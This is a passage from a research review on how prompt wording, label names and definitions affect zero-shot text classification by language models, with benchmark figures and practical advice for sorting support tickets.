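The result for the middle layers supports the first half of that conclusion. The drop in the probe's accuracy in the last layers is harder to interpret. The model's output layer also scores tokens by a linear calculation on the last activations, and with instruction prompts it classified 85.4% of film reviews correctly. The information must therefore still have been in those activations, so the drop may be due more to the probe than to the model.

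Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked at how two prompts with the same meaning diverge inside a model. If h is the vector of activations at some layer, a small difference Δh between the prompts changes the log-probability of an answer y by approximately

Δ log P(y) ≈ g · Δh, so |Δ log P(y)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

where g describes how strongly the answer depends on each activation. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance ‖Δh‖ grew from nearly zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last, and the bound grew with it. A large bound allows the answers to differ but doesn't force them to. Liu and Chu therefore also set the difference to zero at a chosen layer, and this reduced the sensitivity.

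In most of the models tested in one study, the template explained more of the variation in the correct answer's raw score than the question did. A template can shift every option's score by the same amount without changing the model's choice, so this doesn't mean that templates usually decide the answer. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, and all four datasets in this analysis were multiple-choice.

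### Is the remaining spread an artefact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring creates much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording. They tested seven models on six question-answering benchmarks with 12 templates each. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when they scored it by comparing the probabilities of the options. When another language model instead judged whether Gemma's written answers matched the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points and the average accuracy was 90%.

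On competition maths, a matching program that could recognise equivalent expressions gave scores about as stable as a language-model judge's.

Although the averages were stable, many individual answers changed with the template. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, that share was 48%.

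The judge also had the right answer, which a ticket sorter doesn't. A science question usually has one correct answer however the user phrases it, but a classification prompt has to convey the boundaries between categories. The claim needs a test on classification prompts that state the task and list every label.

In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 differently worded prompts for TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by answer type. All 20 listed the same six categories and had the same formatting. GPT-4o mini scored between 54.6% and 80.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B between 39.2% and 75.6%. GPT-4o mini did best when told to examine the question's meaning and identify the expected type of answer, and worst when asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect. Formal prompts averaged only about four points more than conversational ones, so formality alone doesn't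 explain the range.

Liu found much less variation when the same models rated political statements on a six-step scale of truthfulness. GPT-4o mini's average closeness to the correct rating stayed between 0.755 and 0.770 across 20 prompts. Liu suggests that factual knowledge makes a model less dependent on wording. But this score gives partial credit for near misses, so the average can stay stable while many individual labels change. When Liu counted only identical ratings, pairs of prompts agreed on just 46–71% of the statements.

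Errica and colleagues also found unstable answers on TREC, using 30 rewordings that stated the task and the classes. For Llama 3 70B, the ten most unstable questions were all about dates, such as "When was the telephone invented?" The class list included "Number" with no indication of whether dates belonged in it. When the researchers added a sentence stating that they do, the average sensitivity of those ten questions fell from 0.61 to 0.21. The company could look for similar gaps in its own category definitions by running several templates on unlabelled tickets and reading the ones whose labels change most.

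Adding detail to a prompt can make it more or less stable. Describing every class cut Mixtral's average sensitivity from 0.203 to 0.013 on a three-way entailment task. The same change raised Llama 3 70B's sensitivity on DBPedia from 0.018 to 0.058 and lowered its F1 score from 0.95 to 0.74.

Sensitivity also differs between models of similar size. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested models as content moderators that answer with a letter for "flag" or "do not flag". Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless requests in one test set under the original policy, but 49% under a reworded one. The rewording changed the error rates of Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B by at most four percentage points on that set and on a second set about ethics. Swapping the two letters affected Gemma more, raising the share of violations it missed on the ethics set from 6% to 46%.

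Vague prompts and rigid scoring therefore explain many of the extreme results, but wording still matters when the instructions are clear. If the company can afford several runs per ticket, it can use a different template for each run and take the most common label. Liu found that average agreement between GPT-4o mini's labels on TREC was 0.95 when each label came from a vote of ten prompts, compared with 0.71 for single prompts. Voting makes the label more repeatable, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the templates produce.

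### Changing the names in the label list

The company can also keep the template and change only the label names, for example from "technical" to "product fault". Mu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Prompt Complexity for Zero-Shot Classification*, tried synonyms for label names on social science tasks with two early chat models. The synonyms, together with other changes to the prompt, could shift accuracy and F1 by more than 10%.

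Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025), in *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, tested label names more systematically. They used nine datasets for stance classification, the task of deciding whether a text supports or opposes a claim. The prompt told the model to choose from a list, and only the words in that list changed. These are macro-F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B on four of the datasets:

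| Dataset | Original labels | Score with original labels | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspectrum | support, undermine | 80.9 | 37.6 | 83.2 | 90.9 |
| IBMCS | pro, con | 75.9 | 30.0 | 80.5 | 89.8 |
| Snopes | agree, refute | 66.0 | 43.5 | 66.8 | 74.8 |
| Emergent | for, against, observing | 49.4 | 16.6 | 49.6 | 66.0 |

Across all three models in the main experiment, the best and worst label names differed by more than 10 points on every dataset. Rigid scoring can't explain most of this gap, because more than 95% of outputs exactly matched a listed label. Some of the worst sets of names triggered a strong prior toward one label. With "support", "deny" and "neither", for example, Flan-T5 answered "support" almost every time on one dataset.

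The averages on the first two datasets are much closer to the highest scores than to the lowest, so most names worked fairly well and a few did very badly. Some names also differed in meaning, such as "observing" and "neutral", which may explain part of the gap.

The order of the labels had little effect on average, but the effect varied with the names. Reordering a good set of names never improved results by as much as 10 points on any dataset and could lower them by more than 20, while reordering a poor set sometimes improved them a lot. Longer labels, such as "agree with the claim" instead of "agree", also made little difference on average, though results fell by more than 20 points in one case and rose by about 20 in another. These labels only elaborated on the name, and definitions that conflict with it are a separate problem.

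Li and colleagues developed a method called LOADS to choose names without labelled data. It runs the model on 100 unlabelled texts with each candidate set and records the activations of individual neurons in the last layer. It then calculates their kurtosis, a measure of how much a distribution is dominated by extreme values:

kurtosis = average of (a − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here a is a neuron's activation, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the neurons. LOADS picks the names with the lowest kurtosis, because sets of names that produced fewer extreme activations tended to score higher. In the best case, this raised the score from 54 with the original names to 76.

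The correlation that LOADS relies on is modest and doesn't hold for every model and dataset. For Llama 3 8B on stance datasets, it ranged from −0.17 to −0.58. On AG News, it was close to zero for two of the three models. LOADS also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a hosted model would do better to label a few hundred tickets and compare several sets of label names on them.

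### Looking beyond the next token

First-token readouts are especially sensitive to the last words of a template. *Beyond the Next Token* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the labels "tree", "insect" and "grass" and a text that fits none of them. "Tree" got 83% of the rescaled probability when the prompt ended with "It is a", but "insect" got 90% when it ended with "It is an", because "an" goes before a vowel.

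A label might be easier to read a few tokens later, after the grammar of the prompt has less influence. To calculate its exact probability at a later position, the software would have to consider every possible sequence of tokens z that could come before it:

P(label after i tokens | x) = sum over all z of P(z | x) × P(label | x, z)

There are far too many sequences to check. Qian and colleagues instead fill the gap with i placeholder tokens that carry no meaning:

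P(label after i tokens | x) ≈ P(label | x, i placeholders)

The Llama 2 experiments used the token that stands for unknown text. The model calculates a next-token distribution at every position, so one run gives predictions for all the later positions. The smaller model's label comes from one of these positions, chosen by input length. For the larger model, the method takes a vote over several positions and adds a prior correction.

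They tested the method on seven datasets with over 30 prompts each. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across prompts in brackets:

| Model | Next token only | With placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 56.5% (10.2) | 68.7% (0.9) |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.3% (9.0) | 67.5% (6.0) |

Pecher and colleagues got very different results from Qian and colleagues when they added placeholders to their own prompts. On AG News with minimal prompts, the score of the base version of Llama 2 13B fell from 60.5% to 41.5%. Qian and colleagues had reported a rise from 55.8% to 80.5% on the same dataset for a model of the same family and size. The choice of placeholder might explain failures on Llama 3.1 and 3.2, whose vocabularies have no token for unknown text. Llama 2 has one, so differences in the prompts or in how the two teams combined the positions are more likely causes of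 its drop.

With placeholders, the base version of Llama 3.2 scored 50.9% on film reviews with every prompt, down from an average of 82.6% with minimal prompts. The scores were presumably identical because the model gave every review the same label. Consistent scores across prompts are therefore useful only if accuracy is also high.

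## Do models follow a label's name or its definition?

Suppose the company adds a queue called "escalate" only for refund requests from customers on its Enterprise plan. This rule appears only in the label definition, and the name suggests something broader, such as any urgent or angry ticket. If the model follows the name rather than the definition, it will fill the queue with complaints from customers on the free plan.

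An ordinary accuracy test may not show whether a model follows a label's name or its definition, because the two usually agree. A model can correctly label a question about an invoice as "billing" by relying on either the name or the definition, "charges, refunds, invoices and payment methods". To find out which one it uses, researchers have to change them separately.

### Separating names from definitions

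Azizi and colleagues rewrote the same requests by removing only the definitions, replacing only the names with letters, or giving each definition a different category's name. In every version that included definitions, the correct answer was the option whose definition fitted the text. They tested four open typed decision models with 322 to 421 million parameters (three versions of LAYA, and VON) and several larger language models whose label probabilities they read directly.

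The first tests used SST-2 film reviews and two sets of entailment questions, all with informative label names. The table shows accuracy for LAYA-TD, VON and the language model Mistral 7B.

| Names | Definitions | LAYA-TD | VON | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Included | 84.9% | 85.1% | 83.3% |
| Usual | Removed | 85.6% | 51.0% | 78.5% |
| Letters | Included | 79.7% | 85.1% | 79.1% |
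| Letters | Removed | 56.9% | 51.0% | 48.5% |
| Another category's | Included | 13.6% | 85.1% | 52.9% |

LAYA-TD did just as well without definitions as with them. When the names were only letters, definitions raised its accuracy from 56.9% to 79.7%, so it could use them. But when a name contradicted its definition, LAYA-TD scored far below its score with no useful information, so it was mostly following the name. Mistral 7B also lost about 30 points in that case. VON scored the same whatever the names were.

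### When only the definition contains the rule

A model can classify film reviews correctly from the name "positive" without any definition. Azizi and colleagues therefore built PolicyBench, a set of artificial support tickets that a model must either "escalate" or "hold". A program fills in templates from six attributes of each ticket and computes the right answer from them, so there are no labelling mistakes. Each of the seven rules for choosing between the options appears only in the definition of one option. For example, a rule might be "the customer is on the Enterprise plan and asks for money back". Half the tickets belong to each option, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

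| Model | "Escalate" and "hold" | "A" and "B" | "Alpha" and "beta" | "Escalate" and "hold" swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA-TD | 74.2% | 89.3% | 85.4% | 83.6% |
| LAYA-EN | 79.1% | 86.9% | 83.6% | 53.0% |
| VON | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 90.9% | 91.5% | 83.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.3% | 87.7% | 85.8% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 51.4% | 75.3% | 50.0% |

LAYA-TD was 15 points more accurate with meaningless letters as labels than with sensible names. Qwen also gained 12 points and Mistral 15, although neither has a typed decision head. The third LAYA version and a smaller Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored too low on PolicyBench to show whether names mattered.

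LAYA-TD did better with swapped names than with sensible ones, the opposite of what we would expect if it simply followed the names. The names seem to interfere with its use of the ticket. With "escalate" and "hold" as labels, LAYA-TD gave the same answer as it gave for an empty ticket 63.4% of the time, compared with 52.4% for letters. LAYA-EN, by contrast, fell almost to chance when the names were swapped.

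Llama 3.1 8B appears to be an exception because it did worse with letters as labels. With "A" and "B", it chose the same option for 98.6% of the tickets. Azizi and colleagues attribute this to a lack of ability and draw no conclusion from it. However, Llama's score rose from 63.8% to 75.3% with the neutral words "alpha" and "beta", a gain similar to those of the other models. Since it could do the task to some extent, a strong preference for one letter is a likelier explanation.

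### Is the decision head to blame?

An earlier study, *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026), found similar behaviour in Jev itself. The researchers used 1,200 two-way questions on tasks such as checking invoices and classifying security alerts. They swapped the definitions of the two options and checked whether the model still chose the same definition. A model that relied on definitions would switch to the other name.

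Swapping the label names "yes" and "no" changed which definition Laya chose on 76.9% of the questions, compared with 6.5% for "0" and "1". For Jev, the figures were 32.5% and 2.1%. At most 1.3% of Jev's decisions changed when the researchers repeated identical requests, so random variation can't explain the difference. Random strings such as "xg6a6" had about as little effect as neutral names.

According to Azizi and colleagues, the earlier study attributed the problem to the decision head, which scores the options. They looked for the cause in the text each system sends to its model. LAYA writes each option as its name followed by its definition, while VON writes only the definition and uses the name afterwards to report the answer. Azizi and colleagues changed the line of code that writes the options in both systems and left the weights and decision heads unchanged.

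| System | PolicyBench, usual names | Ordinary tasks, usual names | Ordinary tasks, wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA-TD | 74.2% | 84.9% | 13.6% |
| LAYA-TD, names removed | 89.1% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| VON | 85.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| VON, names added | 87.5% | 85.7% | 22.8% |

Removing the names was bound to work, since text can't affect a model that doesn't receive it. Adding names to VON is a more informative test. The same head, previously unaffected by names, led to mostly wrong answers when names and definitions conflicted. Together with the results for Qwen and Mistral, this shows that a typed decision head is neither necessary nor sufficient for the effect.

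The head may still affect the size of the effect. In the revised version of their paper, Sun and colleagues note that names and definitions both enter the input, and they compare how two open models score them. Laya scores a single marker token for each option, while Open-Jev averages over all the tokens of the name and definition, so a one-word name counts for less. Swapping the definitions of "yes" and "no" changed only 19.5% of Open-Jev's decisions. But Open-Jev was much less accurate even before the swap, so it may have favoured one definition whatever the input was.

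### What neutral names cost

Label names often contain useful information. Removing them from LAYA-TD's input lowered its score by four points on the ordinary tasks, and VON, which never receives names, could only guess when it had no definitions. The loss can be much larger with more options. Sun and colleagues gave Laya 683 questions with 3 to 16 options each, and its accuracy fell from 56.4% to 27.8% when letters replaced the names.

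The company should therefore keep "billing" and "technical" if those words describe the queues well. For the Enterprise rule, it could use a neutral name or one that matches the rule more closely, such as "enterprise refund".

Other remedies were weaker or riskier. An instruction to ignore the names and follow the definitions raised LAYA-TD's accuracy on PolicyBench by only 1.4 points. Dividing out the model's answer to an empty ticket, a correction for label priors proposed by Zhao and colleagues, raised LAYA-TD's accuracy from 74.2% to 78.1% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 78.9% to 86.3%, but reduced VON's from 85.2% to 50%. Azizi and colleagues explain that the request with an empty ticket still contains the definitions, which are VON's only information besides the ticket, so the correction removed useful information.

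### Specific definitions and negated questions

The wording of one definition can also affect how a model treats the other. In the first version of PolicyBench, one option was defined by a detailed rule and the other only as "none of the above applies". Swapping the letters A and B between these definitions changed accuracy by 6.6 points for LAYA-TD and 15.3 points for Qwen2.5 7B. When Azizi and colleagues replaced the vague definition with an explicit negation of the rule, the changes shrank to 0.2 and 3.1 points.

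They conclude that the models had favoured the option with the more specific definition. That preference alone wouldn't explain why the letters mattered, so the models probably also favoured one letter. All the PolicyBench results above come from the corrected version. The company could take the same precaution by defining its queues in similar detail, although catch-all options raise further problems.

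Typed decision models also failed to account for negation. On seven sets of yes/no questions, adding "Is it false that" to the start of each question should have reversed the answer. LAYA-TD returned nearly the same probability, so its accuracy fell from 64.2% to 35.8%. An explicit warning about the negation didn't help. VON's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 26.3%, even though label names don't affect it. Qwen2.5 1.5B made the same mistake less often, but still on most questions. It is safer to ask "Is this request unauthorised?" than "Is it false that this request is authorised?"

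### The two-call test

A company can check whether names affect its own classifier without labelling any tickets or seeing the model's weights. Azizi and colleagues suggest sending the same question twice with different names and identical definitions:

1. Ask about a ticket with the options "escalate" and "hold".
2. Ask again with "A" and "B" in their place.
3. Match each probability to its definition and compare the two results.

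If the probabilities are the same, the names aren't affecting the decision. If they differ, the word "escalate" may not be the cause. Llama's results suggest that a preference for the letter A could also produce a difference, so a third call with two neutral words is worthwhile. For a service like Jev, whose answers vary slightly, the company should also repeat an identical request to see how much variation is normal.

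The calls can agree on a wrong answer, since a model that can't do the task may choose the same option both times. Disagreement is more informative. On PolicyBench, LAYA-TD's decisions differed between the two sets of names on 19% of tickets, and on about 90% of those tickets the decision made with the names "escalate" and "hold" was wrong. This check found about two-thirds of the model's errors.

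LAYA-TD's confidence was a poor guide to whether its answers were correct when label names contradicted their definitions. On the ordinary tasks with the usual names, a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 81% of comparisons. With contradictory names, that share fell to 24%, so wrong answers usually had the higher confidence.

### Do larger models follow long codebooks?

When political scientists use language models to classify texts, the instructions come from a codebook, a document that defines each category and explains how to handle difficult cases. Codebooks can define the same label differently. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) note that one project counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, while another excludes them. A model that applies a general meaning of "protest" instead of the codebook's definition will measure the wrong thing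 for at least one of the projects.

Small models show clear signs of following a label's name rather than its definition. Mistral 7B labelled a sentence about education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook's definition of the welfare category "excludes education". It also chose "rally" for an article that contained the word but fitted the definition of a demonstration. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, it did better with category names alone than with names and short definitions, though the full codebook gave the best result.

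One of their tests closely resembles the Enterprise rule. They added a note to the codebook that a category doesn't apply if the text mentions an elephant, then checked whether models applied this exclusion only when the codebook contained the note and the text mentioned an elephant. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B did poorly.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tried a much larger model. They reassigned the definitions in three codebooks so that every definition had a different category's name, then counted how often the models followed the new definition and how often they kept the original label. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

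| Codebook | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Chose another label |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 24.5% | 57.0% | 18.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 24.5% | 45.0% | 30.5% |
| Party manifestos | 0.0% | 49.5% | 50.5% |

The test used only 200 texts per codebook and one rearrangement of the definitions, so the exact figures are uncertain. But even with ten times as many parameters, the model clearly didn't consistently choose labels by their definitions. Training smaller models on labelled examples didn't fix this either. Two of them kept the original labels more often on all three codebooks after training, and their use of the new definitions improved reliably in only one of the six combinations of model and codebook.

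Reassigned definitions are an extreme test because they contradict the labels' ordinary meanings, and some models may treat them as a mistake. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) gave four models false definitions of the labels in an entailment task. GPT-4's responses noted the conflict instead of giving a label, while the three smaller models still classified the texts.

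Definitions often help when they add detail without contradicting the label's name. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) used a codebook that classifies announcing a hunger strike as "threaten", carrying it out as "protest" and ending it as "yield". Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average macro-F1 was 0.457 with names only, 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with examples and rules for difficult cases. However, in a smaller test, reversing the order of the entries in the longest version changed 21.2% of the answers.

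Large models can also respond to a small correction in a definition. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, used Llama 3.3 70B to classify political statements by who gets credit or blame for decisions at European summits. While reviewing the model's errors, they found that the codebook had conflicting rules for statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do. Replacing the category names with codes made little difference, so the names probably weren't the cause. After they clarified one rule, the F1 score for statements that share credit rose from 0.589 to 0.653 on new texts. This is good evidence that the model was using the definitions, but a fix for one model doesn't always work for another. A revision designed for Gemma 4 31B raised Gemma's score on that category and lowered Llama's.

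*What is a protest anyway?* (2025) argues that an incomplete codebook definition creates a bias that remains however accurately a model applies the definition. A model can also look less accurate when the people who labelled the test data followed unstated conventions.

### Do they follow written moderation policies?

Content moderation is a more practical test, because platforms disagree about what to remove. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) gave nine models, with up to 671 billion parameters, different definitions of toxic or hateful messages. With narrow definitions that covered only attacks on groups, the models flagged too few messages, falling short by 7 to 12 percentage points. With broad definitions, they flagged 9 to 13 points too many. The models were therefore not relying on the label's name alone.

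The correct definition raised average accuracy by only about two points over the label's name alone. Across prompts with definitions, examples or automatic improvements, the models corrected just 34.8% of the errors they had made with the name alone. They were especially unlikely to correct errors they had made with high confidence. Some of the errors may reflect inconsistent labels in the data.

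More recent models seem to make good use of detailed policies. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 on posts from the social network Bluesky. They started with category names and short descriptions, then added the reasons for the policy and detailed rules about what counts as a violation. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, the detailed rules roughly halved the share the models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. Human reviewers had judged only 2.7% of the sample unsafe, so the F1 scores depend on about 27 posts. The large drop in flagging is firmer evidence that the rules changed the models' decisions.

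A model's training can make it more or less responsive to a policy. Llama Guard, a model trained to detect set categories of harm, scored an F1 of 0.14 on the same posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from. Giving it Bluesky's full policy didn't close the gap. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to reason from whatever policy the user supplies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test with several policies in each prompt, where an answer counted as correct only if the model applied all of them correctly. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from and 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning.

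Training on policies therefore helped, but the best of these three models still made at least one mistake on more than half of the texts. Asking an ordinary model to reason first may not be enough either. *LPG* (2026), which proposes another policy-based moderation model, warns that free-form reasoning tends to treat the policy superficially and rely instead on what the model learned about safety in training.

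The result from small models carries over only partly to larger ones. Larger models change their answers in response to definitions, especially when these clarify a familiar name, so the company shouldn't assume that its definitions are useless. But Llama 3.3 70B still favoured the original labels when names and definitions conflicted, and the moderation studies of newer models didn't test misleading names. The largest model tested on PolicyBench had 8 billion parameters, and even there the effect of the label names depended on how the model answered. When Qwen2.5 7B wrote out its answer, accuracy was 93.0% with "escalate" and "hold" and 95.1% with letters, a much smaller gap than when the researchers compared label probabilities. Before relying on the Enterprise rule, the company should test its own model on tickets that fit the name but break the rule, such as an urgent refund request from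 a customer on the free plan.

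## How accurate are zero-shot classifiers compared with trained ones?

In most published comparisons, a classifier trained on enough labelled examples is still more accurate than a prompt. The gap can be close to zero when the label names make the categories clear, and more than 30 points when they don't. If the company's staff have already sorted 1,000 old tickets by hand, it could train a classifier on some of them, or keep its prompt and use the tickets only to measure errors.

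### What makes a comparison fair?

A fair comparison has to test both classifiers on the same tickets, since one month's tickets may be easier than another's. It also has to use the same metric for both, because accuracy and macro-F1 can differ widely for the same predictions.

The trained classifier, which researchers call the supervised baseline, should also be a good one. An untuned baseline makes the prompt look better than it is, and a hastily written prompt has the opposite effect. The comparison should include effort too. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, points out that weeks spent writing prompts and checking outputs may take as much work as fine-tuning a model.

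Researchers also have to count the labels used for each classifier. If the company tries 30 prompts on its 1,000 labelled tickets and keeps the best, it has used 1,000 labels, even though none of them appears in the prompt. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) cites research showing that few-shot results look too good when researchers choose their settings with a large labelled set.

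### What earlier benchmarks found

In studies from 2023 and 2024, prompted language models did worse than fine-tuned ones on most classification benchmarks. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) cites five such studies, including those by Ziems and colleagues and by Bucher and Martini. Other research from the time found that prompted models could rival paid crowd workers. These results come from models of that period, so they don't show how large the gap is now.

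BTZSC, which Aarab published in March 2026, compares 38 zero-shot models on 22 English datasets. Two of the model types, rerankers and embedding models, come from search technology. A reranker takes the input together with one label description and scores how relevant they are to each other. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the predicted label is the one whose numbers are most similar to the input's. The table shows macro-F1 for the best model of each type and two more language models.

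| Model | Type | Sentiment | Topic | Intent | Emotion | All 22 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker 8B | Reranker | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Language model | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 8B | Language model | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| GTE-large v1.5 | Embedding model | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| DeBERTa-v3 large | Entailment model | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
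| Llama 3.2 3B | Language model | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

The kind of task affected scores more than the choice among the better models. All five of those models scored at least 0.84 on sentiment, but none reached 0.50 on emotion. Half of the 22 datasets are topic tasks, and seven of those are binary, such as deciding whether a comment is an insult. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to how well a model can sort text into many specific intents, where the reranker led Mistral Nemo by 24 points.

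Aarab limited the benchmark to models with at most 12 billion parameters because he was interested in fast and cheap classifiers, so it contains no frontier model. The language models' scores rose steeply between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which makes 0.67 a poor guide to the scores of much larger models. Other factors also mattered, since Qwen3 4B scored 0.65, far above the slightly smaller Llama. BTZSC ranks zero-shot methods, but it has no supervised baseline, so we can't use it to measure how far they are from trained classifiers.

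### Replacing the classifiers in published papers

Šuppa and Kopčan measured that gap. They screened 18,201 papers from four language-technology conferences held between January 2024 and September 2026, and chose 24 whose models predict a label, a score or a ranking. They made the selection before seeing any of Jev's answers, and deliberately included 15 papers that looked hard. They then replaced each paper's model with Jev and kept the paper's test data, label definitions and metric.

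For each task, the researchers took the instructions from the paper's prompt or annotation guidelines and copied its label definitions word for word. Jev saw no solved examples, and they tuned nothing on the test labels. They counted Jev as a replacement for a method if it scored no more than 0.5 points below the method's score. The table shows results for 10 of the 46 test sets, each scored on the paper's own metric.

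| Task | Possible labels | Jev | Published method | Paper's prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of a physics, maths or other research abstract | 53 | 79.0 | 70.2 | 54.9 |
| Did a chatbot refuse a request? | 3 | 87.0 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Role of each sentence in a biomedical abstract | 6 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 47.6 |
| Hate speech | 3 | 55.6 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| Requests to an assistant (from CLINC150) | 76 | 86.0 | 95.7 | 83.7 |
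| Bank queries (from BANKING77) | 39 | 71.2 | 83.2 | 69.4 |
| Is a piece of life advice safe? | 2 | 78.4 | 96.5 | 74.4 |
| Does a tweet support a claim or target? | 3 | 60.7 | 81.2 | 49.9 |
| Problems with medical devices | 1,154 | 32.9 | 54.0 | 43.0 |
| Relation between two named entities | 352 | 54.1 | 89.1 | – |

Jev replaced the published method on 12 of the 46 test sets. Those 12 come from only seven papers, and four of the 12 come from a single paper on detecting false statements. On the median test set, Jev reached 86% of the published score and cost about 5 cents per 1,000 items. It beat the paper's prompted language model, or came within half a point of it, on 22 of the 30 test sets that had one.

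The result depended heavily on whether the published method had learned from the paper's labelled data. Jev replaced all 8 methods that hadn't, but only 4 of the 38 that had. Two of those four were designed to learn from very few examples. The other two had used the full training data, and Jev tied with one and beat the other by 0.6 points. On this evidence, a prompt can compete with a method that has learned from few or no labels, but it rarely matches one trained on a full dataset.

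These counts don't account for sampling noise. In Šuppa and Kopčan's significance tests, Jev was better on 8 test sets and worse on 30, and the results on the other 8 were inconclusive. Šuppa and Kopčan also favoured hard cases, so the 12 in 46 isn't an estimate for classification tasks in general. A random sample of papers might contain more tasks that a prompt can handle.

Three other models show a similar pattern to Jev. The researchers sent the same requests to Microsoft-Decision-1, OpenAI's Decisions API and Cloudflare's Clef, an open decision model with 27 billion parameters. They left out one very large test set because of its cost. Each model fell into the same broad outcome group as Jev on 37 to 41 of the remaining 45 test sets.

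A model can also score badly on a paper's metric while choosing good labels. One method uses label probabilities to decide which intents remain possible for a request, so even very small probabilities must be accurate. Jev rounds to two decimal places, so it sometimes gave the true intent a probability of exactly zero. On CLINC150, Jev's top choice was right 92.6% of the time, but the rounding gave it a score of 0 on the paper's metric, compared with 97 for the published method.

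### What label names leave out

Šuppa and Kopčan assigned a main cause to each of the 34 test sets where Jev fell short. The most common cause, on 18 of them, was an annotation convention that isn't evident from the label name. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, annotators also used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label in its literal sense and assigned it to 85 posts, while the annotators assigned it to 150.

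The company's staff may have similar habits. Suppose they send every ticket from a reseller to the account team, even if it is about an invoice, and nobody has written this rule down. A classifier trained on their old tickets can learn the rule. A zero-shot classifier will send resellers' invoice tickets to billing, which is a reasonable reading of the instructions but counts as an error.

The researchers attributed another 4 shortfalls to very large sets of uninformative labels and 1 to rounded probabilities. The remaining 11 had other or unclear causes. A language model drafted these explanations, and one researcher checked them and kept the drafted cause in 27 of the 34 cases. Some of the explanations are tentative.

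They also tested the explanation by experiment. A search for better prompts, described below, had produced 65 sentences that stated a dataset's conventions. Adding these to the original questions raised scores by an average of 2.5 points, even after a correction for how common each category was. This supports the explanation, but the complete improved questions raised scores by 14.4 points. Either the 65 sentences captured only some of the missing rules, or most of the improvement came from something else, such as clearer wording or solved examples.

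Šuppa and Kopčan couldn't tell from the task descriptions which tasks need more than a prompt. Jev matched some published methods on tasks whose definitions refer to detailed guidelines, and fell short on many tasks whose definitions don't. The company would have to test its prompt on labelled tickets to find out whether a prompt is enough.

### What do 500 labelled examples add?

Once the company has labels, it can use them to improve its prompt or to train a model. Šuppa and Kopčan compared these options on 13 tasks where Jev had fallen short, giving each approach the same 500 training examples. They measured improvement as the share of the gap to the published method that an approach closed:

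gap closed = (new score − zero-shot score) / (published score − zero-shot score)

When classifying the stance of tweets, for example, Jev scored 60.7 with the original question, and the published method scored 81.2. Better questions raised Jev's score to 77.0, closing about 80% of the gap.

Their method of prompt optimisation leaves Jev's weights alone and searches for better questions:

1. A language model writes several versions of the question, and Jev answers each of them for 400 labelled examples.
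2. For each version, the software fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that learns to predict the correct label from Jev's answer probabilities.
3. The language model sees the four best questions and some of the worst errors, and proposes 20 new versions. This repeats for four rounds.
4. Separate validation examples determine which question, or combination of questions, to keep.

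The regression matters because a question can be useful even when Jev's top choice is wrong. If Jev gives "billing" 0.6 on most billing tickets and 0.9 on most reseller tickets, its top choice is "billing" both times, but the regression can learn to separate the two groups. On the eight tasks chosen for their large gaps, the new search closed 72% of the gap, compared with 35% to 40% for an existing prompt optimiser that scored questions only by Jev's top choice.

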